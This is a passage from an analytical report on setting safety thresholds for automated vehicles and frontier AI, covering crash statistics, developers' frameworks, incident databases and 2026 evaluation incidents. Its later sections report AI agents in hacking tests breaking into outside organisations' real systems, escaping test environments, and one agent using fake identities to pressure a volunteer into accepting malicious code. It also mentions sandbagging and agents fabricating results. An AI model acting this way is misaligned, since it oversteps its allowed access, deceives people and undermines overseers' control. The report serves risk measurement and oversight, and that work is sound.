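In 2016 such a distance looked out of reach. Waymo went from 170.7 million driverless miles at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million six months later, and at that pace it would have passed 275 million in July 2026. But its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. One death raises RAND's requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 578 million. The San Francisco death counts even though the Waymo was stopped, because the human death rate also includes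 crashes involving drivers who were not at fault.

Even a fleet with enough miles could not be compared perfectly with the national rate. The national rate includes freeways and rural roads, while Waymo's figures come from city streets. The national rate also counts a fatal two-car crash once against the miles of both cars, while an automated fleet's rate counts the same crash against the fleet's miles alone, so RAND's test is somewhat too strict. Waymo has also changed its software many times, so a crash-free mile in 2022 is weak evidence about the version on the road today.

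### Proposed thresholds

The easiest threshold to test is that automated vehicles should have fewer crashes than the average human driver. To test it, a regulator would need the fleet's crashes and mileage, plus human crash rates for the same roads. Waymo appears to pass easily for crashes that cause injuries. Outsiders can't tell whether other companies pass, because those companies publish little or no mileage.

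Families for Safe Streets, an American group that represents crash victims, thinks this bar is far too low, since human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States. In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, the group's policy counsel, Marco Conner, proposes that automated vehicles be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average and never worse in any operational design domain.

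Ten times safer means a 90% reduction, and whether Waymo achieves that depends on which outcome is measured. Its serious injury rate is about 19 times lower than the human benchmark, but that figure rests on only three crashes, and the true one could plausibly be as low as seven times. Its rate for all injuries is between five and six times lower, and the Institute's study of police-reportable crashes found a rate about three times lower. A rule that doesn't specify the outcome would let each side choose the figure it prefers. If the outcome were deaths, a fleet would need to drive about 2.75 billion miles without one to show it was ten times safer, which would take Waymo more than a decade at its pace in early 2026.

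The requirement never to be worse in any domain is harder to test, because each domain needs its own data. Austin would have failed on the Institute's figures because of two or three crashes. A fair version of the rule would need a minimum mileage or an allowance for chance. It would also need human crash rates for conditions such as night driving and rain, but Waymo notes that the human mileage figures it uses are annual averages, with no breakdown by time of day.

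Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. But crash statistics cannot easily show how safe careful drivers are, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. A regulator would have to reconstruct dangerous situations and estimate what a careful driver would have done. Waymo makes such estimates in its own testing, using a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard.

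UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping on motorways since 2021, uses a similar idea. It forbids these systems from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. When another vehicle cuts in, a model of a competent and careful driver helps determine which collisions count as preventable. Testers can check compliance on a track or in simulation without crash records, but they have to decide which situations to include.

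NHTSA is moving in the same direction. According to an entry in the federal list of planned rules, published by the White House budget office (OMB), the agency wants to identify driving skills it can assess with "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests. It also wants measures to predict and track safety outcomes. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the agency hopes to finish the rule before the current presidential term ends. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million partnership with an industry standards group to develop performance standards.

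Tests can catch problems that a crash rate misses. Stillman reports that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow down or stop for school buses, and that the company recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed. A car that fails to stop for a school bus but hits no one adds miles without adding a crash, so its crash rate falls. NHTSA has declined to make companies report near misses because of the extra burden.

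Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument supported by test results, to decide whether new software is safe enough. It uses crash data afterwards to check that decision, and does not treat its crash statistics as a threshold either. This order is sensible because crash data is not available until the cars are on the road. But it leaves the first judgement with the company, unless a regulator can examine the safety case and reject it.

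### Confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep crash information private. A detailed narrative, or a list of crashes outside the operational design domain, could show competitors how a system works and where it performs poorly. Federal law protects genuine business secrets, and NHTSA says it cannot share protected information even with state governments. Companies also worry that people will misread the data. According to Engadget, Reuters reported that Tesla disliked the order partly because it thought the figures could mislead consumers.

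The second concern is a better argument for publishing more. Raw crash counts mislead mainly because they lack mileage, and Tesla could address much of the problem by releasing its mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage by area and the identification numbers of the crashes in its analysis, so other researchers can repeat its calculations. These data made the Institute's study possible. Waymo still runs the largest robotaxi service in the country while publishing them. Operators have also reported driverless mileage to California's utilities regulator, which suggests that reporting it would be a manageable burden.

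The case for secrecy is stronger for the details of how a system works, but setting a threshold would require two of the three fields that companies may withhold. Without the narrative, researchers often cannot tell whether a crash was serious enough to compare with police reports of crashes involving human drivers. They also need to know whether a vehicle was inside its operational design domain to apply a rule that it must never be worse than human drivers there. In their comments to NHTSA in 2026, the Insurance Institute, Consumer Reports and the transport departments of Virginia and Texas were among those who raised concerns about public access to the data or about verifying it.

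A 2023 crash involving Cruise shows why incident reports need to be verified. In October of that year, one of the company's automated vehicles dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. An outsider who read only those reports would have badly underestimated how serious the crash was.

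Inspectors could compare a random sample of reports with the vehicles' video and sensor logs, check the mileage, and publish the error rate without revealing how the software works. NHTSA has rejected verification before companies submit their reports because it would delay the reports, but an audit several months later would not. But in June 2026 the agency withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles and making their safety more transparent, as Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports.

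An audit alone might not be enough to support a binding threshold. If NHTSA based the threshold on reports it kept secret, a company that failed to meet it could raise the same objection that defeated the window cord standard. The agency would do better to require every operator to report mileage and a basic description of each crash in a form it can publish, and leave only the technical details to confidential inspection.

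## How capability and harm thresholds for frontier AI are set

Arguments about automated vehicles draw on thousands of crash reports, but there is almost no record of the worst harms that people fear from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. For example, no terrorists are known to have caused an epidemic with a chatbot's help. Officials therefore have no sample to correct for bias, and they could get a representative one only by waiting for disasters to happen.

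Developers and legislators have set thresholds without incident data. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer has said stronger safeguards apply. A harm threshold is an amount of damage, such as a number of deaths, that defines which risks a rule covers. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses all three. Compute determines which models it covers, harm determines which risks count as catastrophic, and large developers must publish the capability thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose such a risk.

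### Capability thresholds

The leading developers describe dangerous skill at cyberattacks in different ways. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if, among other things, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also while it is developing a Critical one.

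Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than without it. Anthropic's 2025 policy referred to the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared these definitions with other developers' and criticised their reliance on words such as "meaningful" and "significant". The wording also changes often. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and Axios reported that August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

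OpenAI's definition describes tasks, so a tester can check whether the model can break into a hardened network. Google DeepMind's definition depends on expected harm, so someone must also estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do. Under either definition, two teams could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

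Small changes in a threshold's wording can also change which models meet it. The framework's Critical level refers to exploits "of all severity levels" in "critical systems". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) restated this more plainly as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. A model could meet the plainer version without meeting the original.

To decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI staff first write a threat model, which describes how someone could use an ability to cause severe harm, and choose automated tests that roughly measure that ability. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI picks in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. A group of company leaders reviews the results and can ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory trials with human participants, before making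 a recommendation. Senior management then makes the final decision. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework does not discuss the details of the tests, so outsiders cannot tell from it which score would count.

The burden of proof also affects how strict a threshold is. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in a model. This takes much less evidence than showing that the model has them. A developer that acts when it cannot rule out an ability will act earlier than one that waits for proof, even if both define the threshold the same way.

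### Why developers measure capability

A model's ability is only one of several things needed for a catastrophe. Someone must also want to cause harm, get past the model's safeguards, obtain any necessary materials and overcome the victims' defences. Developers focus on ability largely because they can test it before release. OpenAI says past deployments provide information about existing risks, but argues that new risks may call for safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that some of these harms could be irreversible, so AI developers may not be able to learn from accidents as airlines did.

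Capability is used as a proxy for harm, much as a head injury score is in a crash test. The link is far weaker, however, because nobody can compare models' scores on a biology test with the number of epidemics that models with those scores have caused. Jackson and colleagues note that the same ability may also be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another, depending on the available defences.

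Capability tests usually err by underestimating what a model can do. Completing a cyberattack in a fair test shows that a model is capable of it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better software around it or a more skilful user. OpenAI therefore treats any one-off test as a lower bound. A high score is better evidence of danger than a low score is of safety. The gap between tested and true capability may be especially large if a model deliberately does badly in tests, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's suggested responses include assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

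### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. To measure it, a developer has to choose a baseline, and the choice can determine whether the model crosses a threshold.

Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a biological weapon with the tools of 2021, a 4% chance with models already on the market and a 5% chance with a new model. The new model adds four percentage points to the 2021 baseline but only one to the current baseline. A developer that requires stronger safeguards at an increase of three points would therefore need them if it used the 2021 baseline but not if it used the current one. If each later model adds one more point to its predecessor, none will cross the threshold on the current baseline, even when the total chance reaches 15%. Jackson and colleagues criticise most developers' frameworks for this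 problem, warning that comparisons with earlier AI can gradually normalise intolerable risks.

The current baseline is still the right one for estimating what a single release will change. If anyone can already download a model that gives novices a 4% chance, withholding the new one prevents only the last percentage point. But judging whether the total risk is tolerable requires a fixed baseline or none at all.

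OpenAI uses different baselines for different risks. For its High threshold in biology, the baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For speeding up AI research, it is the company's own researchers in 2024. The High threshold for cyberattacks refers to "existing bottlenecks" without giving a year. The fixed dates are a strength because the biology threshold will not get easier to stay below as other companies release more dangerous models.

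OpenAI has a marginal risk clause that lets it reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker protections. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom, but developers could still lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

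### Harm thresholds

Legislators and some developers have set numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm. California's SB 53 covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These risks include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act used a figure of 100 people when the legislature first passed it in June 2025. Later amendments brought the law, which takes effect in January 2027, closer to California's.

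| Threshold | People | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

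These figures look like round numbers that describe what their authors mean by a catastrophe. None appears to come from a record of AI incidents, and no such record could have produced them. They also imply different trade-offs between lives and money. California's figures equate one death or serious injury with about $20 million of damage, while OpenAI's imply closer to $100 million.

The lack of data matters less here than it would for a speed limit. A harm threshold determines which risks a developer must assess, and a developer worried about an engineered epidemic would have to assess it whether the figure was 50 deaths or 100. Counting only the harm from a single incident may matter more. If criminals used a model to steal $2 million from each of 1,000 companies, the total would be $2 billion, but each theft might count as a separate incident and fall far below the threshold.

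These thresholds also don't specify a probability of harm, whereas a safe speed for pedestrians is often defined by a 10% risk of serious injury. SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" without specifying how likely the harm must be, and OpenAI does not say what probability of thousands of deaths it would accept. A one-in-ten chance of such a disaster would presumably call for very different safeguards than a one-in-a-million chance.

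### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks, among other duties. The developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can change the threshold or designate models below it as posing systemic risk. SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher, 10^26, to define a frontier model.

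Developers can estimate training compute before they start. For a typical language model it is roughly

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens),

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens uses about 6 × 10^24 operations and falls below the European threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it uses 1.2 × 10^25 and exceeds it.

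This makes training compute a convenient way to decide which developers have to do safety assessments, but it is a poor measure of danger because it is a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk. If better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could match one that previously needed 1.5 × 10^25. A finished model can also perform better when it reasons for longer before answering, which adds no training compute.

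OpenAI has suggested a measure somewhat closer to ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *p*_i to each of the *n* tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

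exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*_i).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also came from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator that adopted this measure would need a common test text and an independent tester, or it would have to trust the companies' own figures, as NHTSA largely does with crash reports.

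### How developers' frameworks score

In a study at the risk management organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each criterion from 0 to 100%. One or two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best answer to each criterion would have scored 54%.

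The frameworks scored especially low on risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk a developer will accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine scored below 10%. No developer expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none described a process for choosing it.

Most frameworks also did not specify a test result that would trigger action. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, usually because they relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Some were much more precise about when to test. Naver, a South Korean technology company, scored 90% for committing to evaluations every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. But a strict timetable is of limited use without a specified result that would trigger action. None of the frameworks scored above 10% for measurable standards for safeguards, such as a maximum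 rate at which users can trick a model into helping with a dangerous request.

The overall scores deserve some caution. SaferAI researchers had helped write the risk management framework behind the criteria, so a low score partly measures how much a developer's approach differs from the researchers' own proposal. SaferAI had also contributed to the framework of G42, which came third. The study assessed written commitments but not their quality, so a developer could score well with a precise threshold that was far too high. Rankings also vary between assessments. This one gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

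The specific gaps in the frameworks are better evidence than the rankings, because anyone can check whether a framework states a probability. Anthropic's results may be out of date, because it has since replaced the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored.

### Deriving a threshold from a risk model

Jackson and colleagues propose estimating risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. Each variable, or node, has a few possible states, and arrows show which nodes influence others. Each node also has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states among the nodes that influence it.

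One approach starts with a threshold in words, which a model crosses if its knowledge, use of tools and ease of access change attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope, or in some other sudden way. It then narrows this to phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal information or money. The attacker variables include how realistic the messages are, how well they are tailored to the victim, how much of the work is automatic and how many messages go out. The defender variables include email filters and staff training. The example network ends with the probability that an employee opens a malicious email.

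The probabilities would come from model tests, attempts to get past safeguards, reports on criminals' methods, figures on past attacks, studies of how people respond, and expert judgement. The finished network would give the probability that the risk is, say, low, medium, high or intolerable, and update it as new evidence arrived. It could also show which ability or defence affected the result most.

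Jackson and colleagues do not get as far as calculating a risk or proposing a number for the threshold. A small invented network shows what the calculation would involve. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a phishing message is of expert quality. Email filters miss 10% of expert messages and 5% of ordinary ones. For the chance that someone clicks on a message that gets through, take two figures from an experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite: 54% for messages that an AI system researched and wrote, and 12% for ordinary phishing. The probability that a message succeeds is then

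0.6 × 0.10 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.12 ≈ 0.035,

or 35 successes per 1,000 messages. If a new model raises the share of expert messages to 90%, the figure rises to 49. If filters then improve and miss only 3% of expert messages, it falls to 15, which is lower than before the new model appeared. A capability threshold would register only the first change.

The network can also be used to infer the quality of a message from whether the attack succeeded. In the original example, about 93% of successful messages were of expert quality, compared with only 60% of all messages. Because of outcome-based sampling, an investigator who studied only successful attacks would greatly overestimate how often criminals use expert-quality messages.

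To get a threshold from this, someone would still have to decide how many successes per 1,000 messages are too many. Jackson and colleagues accept that society has to define intolerable risk because statistics cannot. Their method can separate that decision from the estimate of risk, whereas the developers' phrases tend to combine the two.

### Relying on expert judgement

Experts would have to supply many of the probabilities in such a network. Researchers usually get these through expert elicitation, which means questioning experts in a structured way and combining their answers. One established version, Cooke's method, gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

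The main advantage of elicitation is that it can produce an estimate before anything has gone wrong. Jackson and colleagues point to networks that others have built for ecological damage, ship collisions and chains of accidents at chemical plants, where data are also scarce. Elicitation also makes disagreements easier to locate. Two experts who disagree about whether a model is dangerous may find that they agree about its abilities and differ only about how well email filters work, which they can test.

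Researchers can combine expert opinion with data by treating the opinion as if it were a sample of a certain size. Suppose an expert thinks 60% of phishing messages are of expert quality, and investigators then find nine such messages in a sample of 30. If the opinion counts as 10 observations, the combined estimate is

(6 + 9) / (10 + 30) = 37.5%.

If it counts as 100 observations, the estimate is (60 + 9) / 130, or 53%. Jackson and colleagues suggest basing this weight on the expert's own confidence, which seems risky because an overconfident expert's estimate could outweigh a lot of evidence. The sample may also be biased. If the 30 messages came from a spam folder, they would leave out the ones that got past the filter.

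Experts can also agree on an estimate that turns out to be wrong. In a model from a 2022 study that Jackson co-wrote, AI matched human experts at phishing, with a 30% click rate, only if AI progress was assumed to be fast. Two years later, the AI system in the experiment above reached 54%, about the same as the human experts in that test. One experiment does not discredit the earlier model, but it suggests that estimates of AI's abilities can go out of date quickly.

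Published figures don't always help in setting thresholds. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. AI may have caused some of the increase, but ChatGPT was released only halfway through that period, and better detection could also have raised the count. Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products.

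The hardest problem is checking the result, because researchers have no set of AI catastrophes with which to test this kind of network. Jackson and colleagues suggest feeding it older data and seeing whether it predicts more recent attacks. That test would be useful for phishing, which is common, but much less useful for an attack on a power grid. Officials could then place more confidence in an exact-looking probability than the evidence justifies.

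### Words or numbers

Developers have some good reasons to describe thresholds in words. Tests quickly become outdated, and a fixed score could be too strict for one model and too lax for another. OpenAI says its decisions reflect "holistic judgment", which lets it consider how reliable each test was. Some of Google DeepMind's thresholds cover misaligned models, which might pursue goals their developers did not intend. The company calls these thresholds exploratory and does not attach explicit criteria for acceptable risk to them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, say the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, but warn that emerging safety practices may undermine established ways of managing risk.

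Critics reply that vague wording lets a developer move the threshold as its models approach it. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit risk tolerance would at least make any later weakening visible. Their example is xAI, whose draft framework had specific capability thresholds. The final version of August 2025 dropped those thresholds, a month after the company released a model whose results on cyber tests exceeded them.

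Some developers have worded their thresholds more precisely. Magic, an AI coding company, set its cyber threshold partly at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's costs. Meta refers to flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks. The company later removed the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

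These numbers are easier to test than "meaningful uplift", but they are not necessarily better measures of danger. A tenfold fall in the cost of an attack that remains unaffordable could matter much less than a smaller fall that lets many more people afford one. The developers' caution about setting numbers is therefore reasonable for test scores, but it does not explain why they don't say how much risk they would accept. That is a value judgement and does not have to wait for better tests.

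SB 53 may encourage developers to keep their thresholds vague. Developers face fines of up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, and proving that a company ignored a stated score is much easier than proving that it misjudged "meaningful" assistance. A regulator could reduce this incentive by requiring every framework to name the test results that would trigger action, and letting developers revise them if they publish their reasons. OpenAI already chooses such scores in advance for its automated tests, so it would mainly have to publish them.

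## What AI incidents and tests can show about a threshold

After a developer names the test result that would trigger stronger safeguards, someone still has to decide whether a model has reached it. In 2026, the evidence for that decision came from public databases of AI incidents, companies' accounts of their own mishaps, and tests by developers, a government institute and independent researchers.

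The flaws in these records matter more for some questions than for others. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, so one well-documented case can show that a model has an ability, however the case came to light. Estimating how often a model causes harm also requires a denominator, such as the number of times it was used. A lack of incidents is weak evidence on both questions, because a model may have an ability that nobody has used yet, or may have caused harm that nobody noticed.

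### Public incident databases

Researchers who study AI harms often use three public collections: the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Contributors submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, mostly from the news. The OECD's monitor uses AI to write its summaries. One of its entries, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September and covers events between April and July.

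An incident must pass six filters to appear in a public database, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI as the cause, and a record must survive. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

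The chances of passing each of the six filters multiply. Suppose that a chatbot's shocking answer to an American user has a 90% chance of passing each filter, while a biased decision about a loan has a 50% chance. The first gets into the database 53% of the time (0.9^6) and the second 1.6% of the time (0.5^6), so the database over-represents the first kind by a factor of 34. A bias of about that size would explain the old pedestrian risk curves, but nobody has a national count of AI harms to use in correcting the AI database.

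Studies find that AI incident databases favour incidents reported in English and incidents in the United States. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media cover, and that almost all submissions come from reports in English. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), the United States accounts for 46.9% of AIAAIC's incidents and China for 5.9%. The same paper warns that some entries may not count as AI incidents under some definitions, so the total is not a reliable minimum count.

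Slow harms are especially likely to be missing from incident data. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that the two databases it used define an incident as a single event, which leaves out damage that builds up over time. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives emotional dependence on chatbots as an example of such damage. Every account of those incidents came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none came from a child.

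Counts for each company are also hard to interpret. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 incidents to companies and found more for OpenAI than for any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's products may be more dangerous than others, but they also have very many users and get heavy press coverage. The same problem made Tesla look bad in NHTSA's crash file.

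Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Contributors report more incidents when AI gets more public attention, but journalists may stop covering its failures once AI becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that the second effect is much larger. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes using Manski's bounds to account for unreported incidents, but the bounds will be very wide if most incidents go unreported.

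Anyone can check a database entry against the news report behind it, but this is usually not enough to find out what the AI system did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that these databases depend on voluntary reports, which rarely include sensitive records such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools, so the cause of a failure may be recorded far back in its logs.

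### Compulsory reports

The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

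These laws should bring in cases that journalists never hear about, but they have gaps too. Most of the incidents that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not count. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, so outsiders will mostly see anonymised summaries. In Europe, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* found that a draft code of practice asked developers to analyse the root cause of an incident without explaining how to do it or what information to use. Neither law requires developers to report how many times they ran the model without an incident.

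### What developers disclosed in 2026

The best-known AI incident of 2026 came to light because the victim noticed it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible and said its own security team had also spotted unusual activity. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

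Outsiders have been able to check part of OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published a 91-page analysis in August. Their researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. A week studied because something went wrong cannot show how often things go wrong in other weeks. OpenAI's report describes earlier trouble, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

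Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching old transcripts of its own hacking tests for incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. Three organisations were affected, one of them in four of the runs. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open.

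Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500, but the denominator is every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and most of those environments may have been properly sealed. If the connection was open in only 1,000 runs, the rate among those was 0.6%, or about one in 170. An official who wanted to know how a model behaves when it can reach real systems would need the second rate. The count of incidents may also be incomplete. Anthropic had revealed a fourth incident by September, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

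Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A collection of victims' reports would therefore have included the attack on Hugging Face but missed these two intrusions. Companies can find such incidents by searching their own logs, but the number they find depends on how thoroughly they search. According to the same CBS article, Anthropic had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. A developer with weaker monitoring might have found no such case to report, and would then have looked safer.

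Some commentators wondered whether the companies' disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This is implausible for OpenAI because Hugging Face made an independent announcement. Anthropic's account is harder to check because the company did not name the victims in its post. However, Anthropic promised to publish one redacted transcript and was discussing a review that would give METR access to all the transcripts.

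METR would like such reviews to become routine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents built by leading companies went against what users wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. That access would help explain why particular agents misbehaved, but the 44 cases still could not show how often agents misbehave, for the same reason that NHTSA's hand-picked crash investigations cannot show how common an injury is.

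### A record with a denominator

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident while running AI agents through a hacking challenge on simulated networks. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and it stopped the tests within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* gives much better figures because it counts every run, including those in which nothing went wrong. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

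Most of these actions came from one of the seven models. The table gives the number of runs for each model and a 95% interval for the share of those runs that included an unsanctioned action, calculated as if the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
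| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left behind. AISI also says that the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. The intervals therefore understate the uncertainty, and the difference between the two named models may be smaller than it looks.

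AISI's rate of one run in 12 is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500, but the agents need not have behaved very differently to produce this gap. AISI deliberately gave every agent internet access and counted failed attempts. Anthropic's six runs were all successful break-ins, and its total included many runs that may have had no internet access. Even when both organisations report honestly, their choice of denominator can make their rates differ by a factor of a thousand.

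Even so, the 21% is not an estimate for ordinary use. AISI had switched off the filters developers use to block dangerous hacking requests. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI warns that it can't say how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

Weighting would not help here because it only changes how much each run in the sample counts, and AISI's sample has no runs with the filters on. To estimate a rate for ordinary use, a researcher would have to run the same challenge again with the normal safeguards in place.

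The result is still good evidence about capability, since it shows that at least one model could plan and sustain a deception of real people without being told to deceive anyone. AISI is also independent of the companies that built the models, but its test had gone wrong, so it had its own reputation to protect. It was arranging for METR to review the incident.

### A randomised trial in biology

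For biological weapons, researchers can measure uplift directly by giving some people access to AI and comparing them with people who have none. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the best language models of mid-2025, which had no safety filters. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

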